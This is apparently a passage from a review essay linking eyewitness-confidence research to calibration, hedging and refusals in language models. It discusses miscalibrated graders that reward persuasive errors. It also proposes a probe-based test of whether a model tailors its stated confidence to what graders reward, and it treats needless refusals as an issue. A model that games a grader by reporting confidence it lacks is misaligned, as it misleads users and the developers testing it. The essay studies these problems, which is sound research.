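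All these methods depend on accurate grading. In the squared-error calculation, *p* is the probability that the grader will *mark* an answer right, which equals the probability that the answer *is* right only if the grader is accurate.

Automatic graders often reject right answers because of their wording. Terven and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched one of a list of accepted answers, ignoring minor differences in form. They reviewed a sample of 150 responses, with help from ChatGPT. Of the 62 responses originally marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. They chose the sample to include particular kinds of response, so these figures are not an overall error rate. Correcting the marks did not change the main finding on TriviaQA.

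A grader that rejects right answers during training could teach a model to be too cautious. Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right, but the grader rejects a quarter of right answers and all wrong ones. The model will earn credit only 60% of the time, so the RLCR reward is highest if it states 60% confidence. If the model learns to do this and answers only when its confidence is at least 75%, it will decline a question it should answer.

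A grader who approves persuasive errors has the opposite effect. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve all of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. They will approve 75% of its answers, so the reward is highest when the model states 75% confidence, although its accuracy is only 50%. A sound reward formula cannot correct this, and a developer who tests the model with the same raters will conclude that it is well calibrated. Lineup researchers avoid a similar mistake by staging the crime themselves, so they know who the culprit is.

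Using a different grader for testing can reveal some of these problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one model to grade answers in training and another to grade the tests. Wei and colleagues had three models grade their results on CRAG and found error rates between 18% and 20%. This agreement is reassuring, but the graders may make the same mistakes.

### Testing whether trained confidence is truthful

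Most of these researchers tested models with the same penalties or levels of caution they had used in training. Terven and colleagues tested new thresholds. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions that models trained by reinforcement learning answered by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not their training reward had varied with the threshold. A model that adjusted correctly to the higher threshold should have answered far fewer questions.

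A stronger test would use stakes and topics absent from training. Developers could train a model on trivia with small penalties for wrong answers, then ask it medical or legal questions with large ones. They would need to measure its accuracy on the questions it answers, holding the share answered constant, and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on each topic.

They should also compare the model's stated confidence with a separate estimate from a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer is right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often made a model's token probabilities and the agreement among its samples less informative, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. But a probe retrained on the new activations worked about as well as before. A model's activations can therefore contain useful information about its likely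 errors even when its other signs of confidence have become worse.

Højmark and colleagues' method could show whether a model's statements depend on that information or on what the grader rewards. Developers could train one copy of a model on documents that describe graders as rewarding bold answers, and another on documents that describe them as rewarding caution, then ask both copies the same questions. If the copies were equally accurate and their probes gave similar estimates, but one stated much higher confidence, the model would be adjusting its statements to suit the grader. The developers would need to train the probes on questions with carefully checked answers, because a probe trained on a grader's incorrect marks would repeat those errors.

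## How jurors and users read confidence, hedges and refusals

An honest statement of confidence is useful only if the listener interprets it correctly. Suppose a model has been trained to say "I'm fairly sure" only about answers that are 70% likely to be right. A user who takes the phrase to mean 95% will still trust the model too much, and one who takes it to mean 40% will ignore good answers. A truthful witness can mislead a jury in the same way. Listeners also draw on their own beliefs and on whatever else they know about the case.

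### How much a confident witness sways jurors

*Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) combined 35 studies in which volunteers acted as jurors. Confident witnesses were more persuasive, but only by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, which means the average juror who hears a confident witness is more convinced than about 58% to 64% of jurors who hear a less confident one.

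Jurors gave as much weight to confidence expressed at trial as to confidence expressed at the lineup, although praise and preparation for trial can inflate a witness's confidence after the lineup.

Jurors also consider how well the witness saw the culprit. *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022) reports an experiment in which 752 people read testimony about a stolen purse. The witness had either seen the thief's face clearly or had a poor view because of distance, darkness or a face mask. The table shows how readers rated the accuracy of her identification, from 0 to 10.

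| | Very confident witness | Moderately confident witness |
|---|---|---|
| Good view | 6.48 | 5.72 |
| Poor view | 4.20 | 4.01 |

When the view was poor, people believed both witnesses less, and they believed the very confident one barely more than the other. The evidence for this second effect is borderline, because it was statistically significant only after Lebensfeld excluded people who had read too fast. But Lebensfeld and Smalarz had found a similar pattern in three earlier experiments. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when an expert testified that confident witnesses are reliable even after a poor view.

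*Judging memory* (2020) suggests why people discount a confident identification when they learn that the witness had a poor view. They tend to assume that confidence comes from a good view, so learning otherwise may take away their reason to trust it. They seem to overcorrect, because even after a poor view a confident identification is much better evidence than a hesitant one.

Admitting doubt can protect a witness's credibility. Lebensfeld describes experiments by Tenney and colleagues in which jurors at first found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one, but the order reversed after they learned that the witness had made a mistake. In Lebensfeld's own experiment, readers' average rating of a witness's identification rose from 4.92 to 5.29 after they learned that she had been right about details she was sure of and wrong about one she had doubted. Every reader received this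 information and saw the testimony again, so the second reading may explain part of the rise.

Hedging can earn trust if the listener later finds out which statements were right. Jurors seldom find out whether an identification was right, and chatbot users don't find out whether an answer was right if they never check it.

### Witnesses' confidence and other people's confidence in them

Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, tested whether people can recognise a mistaken witness. They showed 487 Americans recordings of real witnesses to a filmed laptop theft. Each participant judged four identifications, two right and two wrong. Participants believed 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the false ones. Because half of the identifications were correct, one that participants believed was about 68% likely to be right.

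Some viewers first read a warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others read benchmarks based on Wixted and Wells's review, for example that highly confident witnesses are right about 95% of the time. Neither instruction significantly improved their judgements. The benchmarks fit the task poorly because they come from identifications of suspects, whereas the false identifications in this study seem to have included picks of any face in a lineup without the culprit.

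The more successful viewers more often mentioned what witnesses had said about their view, their confidence and how hard the decision was. This is a reason to show jurors a recording of the original identification, provided that nothing had already contaminated the witness's confidence.

We might expect a police officer to judge an identification better than a juror, because the officer watches it and can ask questions. Lindsay, Nilsen and Read (2000), in *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses’ Versus Investigators’ Confidence*, assigned 144 pairs of students to be witness and investigator. The witness watched a man on video for either three minutes or ten seconds. The investigator, who had not seen the video, ran an eight-person lineup and questioned the witness about the decision. Both then privately rated how likely the decision was to be right.

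| | Witness's own rating | Investigator's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy, all decisions | .55 | .38 |
| Correlation with accuracy, identifications only | .68 | .50 |

The investigators tended to believe the witnesses, judging 89% of the correct identifications to be accurate but recognising only 44% of the false ones as inaccurate. Of the 51 identifications they rated as more likely right than wrong, 31 were correct. Their ratings added no significant information once Lindsay and colleagues accounted for the witness's own rating and the length of the video.

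The witnesses' correlations are high partly because the two videos differed so much. Trained detectives might judge witnesses better than students do, but many know who the suspect is and want an identification. Police should record the witness's own confidence rating, because an officer's impression is a poor substitute.

### What "pretty sure" means to different people

The US Department of Justice advises police to have witnesses state their confidence in their own words, which vary widely. In *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence*, Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024) collected statements about 1,099 identifications and found 132 distinct expressions of confidence. About a third of the witnesses gave a number without being asked for one.

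*Interpreting eyewitness confidence* reports that people differed widely when they translated verbal expressions of confidence into numbers, especially expressions of low confidence. Even "completely certain" did not always get the highest rating.

People also interpret a witness's confidence differently when they know who the suspect is. Grabman and Dodson (2018), in *Prior knowledge influences interpretations of eyewitness confidence statements*, asked 181 people to imagine they were police officers and to translate witnesses' statements of confidence into percentages. The participants knew that the witnesses had not been told who the suspect was.

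| Whom the witness picked | Moderate statement, such as "pretty sure" | Strong statement, such as "very certain" |
|---|---|---|
| The police suspect | 66% | 85% |
| Someone in a lineup with no marked suspect | 56% | 76% |
| A filler | 49% | 75% |

The statements differed slightly, with witnesses who picked the suspect "pretty certain" and those who picked a filler "pretty sure", so the wording may explain some of the gap. But in a later experiment, even people who read numbers such as "60% sure" were influenced by knowing who the suspect was when they interpreted a witness's confidence.

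A witness's explanation can also change how people interpret their confidence. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017) report in *Judging guilt and accuracy* that people discount highly confident witnesses who justify their choice with a visible feature, as in "I remember his chin". One possible reason is that a listener can look at the chin and decide it is too ordinary to identify anyone.

According to research quoted in Palo Alto University's *Accuracy of eyewitnesses identifications of criminal suspects*, a witness's confidence predicts accuracy when expressed in their own words, as it does when given as a number. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in how listeners interpret those words.

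### What users think a model knows

Much like the investigators, users of a language model have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose. The researchers took three models' confidence from their token probabilities, then showed 301 participants the models' answers with explanations. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

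The table compares how well the models' confidence and the users' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Users who read its ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The users were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the models' answers were right, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. When users replaced the model's answer with their own in the multiple-choice tests, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

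Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A user who expected ordinary questions would reasonably have guessed higher. The choice of questions does not explain the poor discrimination. A likely cause is that the explanations supported an answer the model had already chosen, and probably contained few signs of doubt.

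In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and whether the wording was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, as they should. But they also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation can therefore offset some of the benefit of a hedge.

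The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those, users' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected these judgements afterwards, and nobody used a system whose hedges always matched its confidence. All three models are also old.

### Whether a model's hedges mean the same thing each time

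Matching words to confidence requires a model to use its phrases consistently. If a model always said "perhaps" where people would say "almost certainly", users could still learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged the confidence that went with each phrase.

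Within one kind of task, each phrase expressed a fairly stable level of confidence. Using the average confidence for each phrase to predict GPT-5's confidence would give an error of about 11 percentage points on the same kind of question and 26 on a different kind. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so the choice of hedge conveyed little.

Most models seemed to keep their phrases in roughly the same order from task to task. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between orderings was .88, but it fell to .27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. The useful distinction for that model was mostly between hedging and not hedging. A developer who wants to tell users what "likely" means would need separate figures for each model and kind of question. These should come from checked answers rather than agreement between samples.

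Models also hedge so seldom that users can't treat an unhedged answer as reliable. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with a key detail missing. Of the models' wrong answers, 75% contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the models' wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

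Language models may be less likely to give probabilities to the people who most need them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedges depends heavily on where they are placed. Participants could accept or reject an AI partner's contribution at each turn. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In another condition, the researchers placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which put them on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall.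 Neither fall was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that poorly placed hedges reduce trust in right answers about as much as in wrong ones.

### How graders score hedged answers

If graders dislike hedges, preference training will discourage hedging. Language models used as graders can have this bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored pairs of answers to job interview questions, one hedged and one confident. All seven gave the hedged answers lower average scores. The smallest gap was 0.41 points. The largest was 1.30 points, from Llama 3.3 70B, which gave hedged answers an average of 2.44 and confident answers an average of 3.74.

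Many of those hedges had little to do with accuracy. One candidate said "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving", while the other said the same thing without "I think". A grader that marks down the first answer is penalising the way the candidate speaks. The experiment does not show how the same models would score an answer that expressed honest doubt about a date or a drug dose.

Clear grading instructions can counteract the bias. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point scale for honesty. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 point if it is confident and 2 if it is not. "I don't know" gets 3, the same as a confident answer with minor errors. But a grader can apply this scale only if it can identify wrong answers.

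The evidence about human graders is less direct. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment thought hedged answers were less likely to be right, which is a sensible way to read a hedge. Graders could therefore favor unhedged answers because they think those answers are more likely to be right, even if they don't dislike hedging.

### Who should decide how much confidence is enough

Given these misreadings, it may be safer for an unsure witness or model to say "don't know". In The Jury Expert, Weber and Perfect gave this as one reason to offer witnesses that option, since people can't reinterpret "don't know" the way they can "50% sure". Grabman and Dodson's results support their worry about numerical confidence. Jonathan Vallano and Steve Charman added that a witness who guesses and picks a filler loses credibility for any later lineup, while one who says "don't know" can still view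 a lineup with a new suspect.

One argument against refusals is that they discard information. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) argue that an identification should be considered together with the witness's confidence in it. A hesitant identification might justify a search for more evidence, but never a conviction. If the witness says only "don't know", the police lose that lead, and the witness has in effect set the same confidence threshold for the detective and the jury.

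The same conflict arises when two people with different stakes ask a model the same question. Suppose the model has a calibrated confidence of 90% that a sauce contains no peanuts. One user merely dislikes peanuts. If she eats the sauce, she gains 1 point if it has no peanuts and loses 1 point if it does. The other user is allergic, so he gains 1 point if it has no peanuts but loses 99 if it does. Either can skip the sauce and score 0. She should eat it if she is more than 50% sure it has no peanuts, and he should eat it only if he is more than 99% sure.

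| The model's reply | Average result for the user who dislikes peanuts | Average result for the allergic user |
|---|---|---|
| "It has no peanuts", which both believe | +0.8 | −9.0 |
| "I don't know", so both skip the sauce | 0 | 0 |
| "It has no peanuts, 90% sure", which both interpret correctly | +0.8 | 0 |

The graded answer is best because each user can apply a personal threshold, but only if the allergic user understands that 90% is not enough. Each percentage point of risk that he misreads it as certainty and eats the sauce lowers his average score by 0.09 points. With one user of each kind, the graded answer has a higher total score than a refusal only if the chance of misreading is below about 9%. With ten users who dislike peanuts for every allergic one, the limit rises to 89%. A developer may reasonably reject this way of adding up scores, because it lets many small pleasures outweigh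 a serious allergic reaction.

The best policy therefore depends on the audience. A doctor who knows a model's record can use "70% sure", so withholding that figure wastes information. When the audience is general and a mistake would be dangerous, a developer has more reason to have the model answer only when it is highly confident, or to have it give a tentative answer with a warning, such as telling anyone with an allergy to check the label. The model could also ask about the stakes first, although experiments with stated penalties for wrong answers suggest that models adjust their caution imperfectly.

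### What a refusal says about the question

A listener can learn something from a refusal, because witnesses say "don't know" more often when the suspect is innocent, as Vallano and Charman noted. An innocent person's face usually matches the witness's memory less well than the culprit's, so more witnesses cannot confidently identify or rule out any face.

Suppose 25% of witnesses say "don't know" when the suspect is innocent and 15% do when the suspect is guilty. If the other evidence made guilt 50% likely, a "don't know" lowers the probability to 15 / (15 + 25), or about 38%. That is weak evidence of innocence, and police should not record it as no evidence. But a witness who saw only the thief's back would say "don't know" about any lineup, so her answer is not evidence about this suspect, and police need to ask why a witness cannot decide.

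Similarly, a user can learn something about a question from a model's refusal only if the model would probably have answered a sound question of the same kind. Sadi and colleagues measured this by removing the key detail from each question, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models declined or asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and 1.7% of the complete ones, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Most refusals of "complete" questions were also justified, because those questions referred to multiple-choice options that the researchers had not shown.

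An answer is much weaker evidence that a question is sound. The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions but also 66.3% of the incomplete ones, usually with no stated assumptions.

A model's refusal is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when the thing, if real, would be famous. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a court case is invented, and the model declines 90% of questions about invented cases.

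| If the case were real, it would be | Chance that the model declines if it is real | Chance that it is invented, after the model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 5% | 95% |
| Obscure | 60% | 60% |

These rates are hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to any model that declines questions about unfamiliar names. Its refusal is good evidence that a supposedly famous case doesn't exist, but poor evidence if the case is obscure, because the training text may not have covered it.

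Other refusals reflect only the model's limits or its developer's rules. For example, a model may decline because an event happened after its training ended or because a policy forbids the subject. A refusal is also uninformative if the model declines nearly everything. Users can check for this by asking a similar question whose answer they already know. If the model declines that too, its first refusal probably had little to do with what the user asked.

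Developers can make refusals more useful by having the model give its reason. "Which chief do you mean?" points to a fault in the question, while "I don't have information about events this recent" points to a limit of the model. The stated reason can be wrong, so developers should test these reasons on questions with known faults and on sound questions that the model cannot answer.
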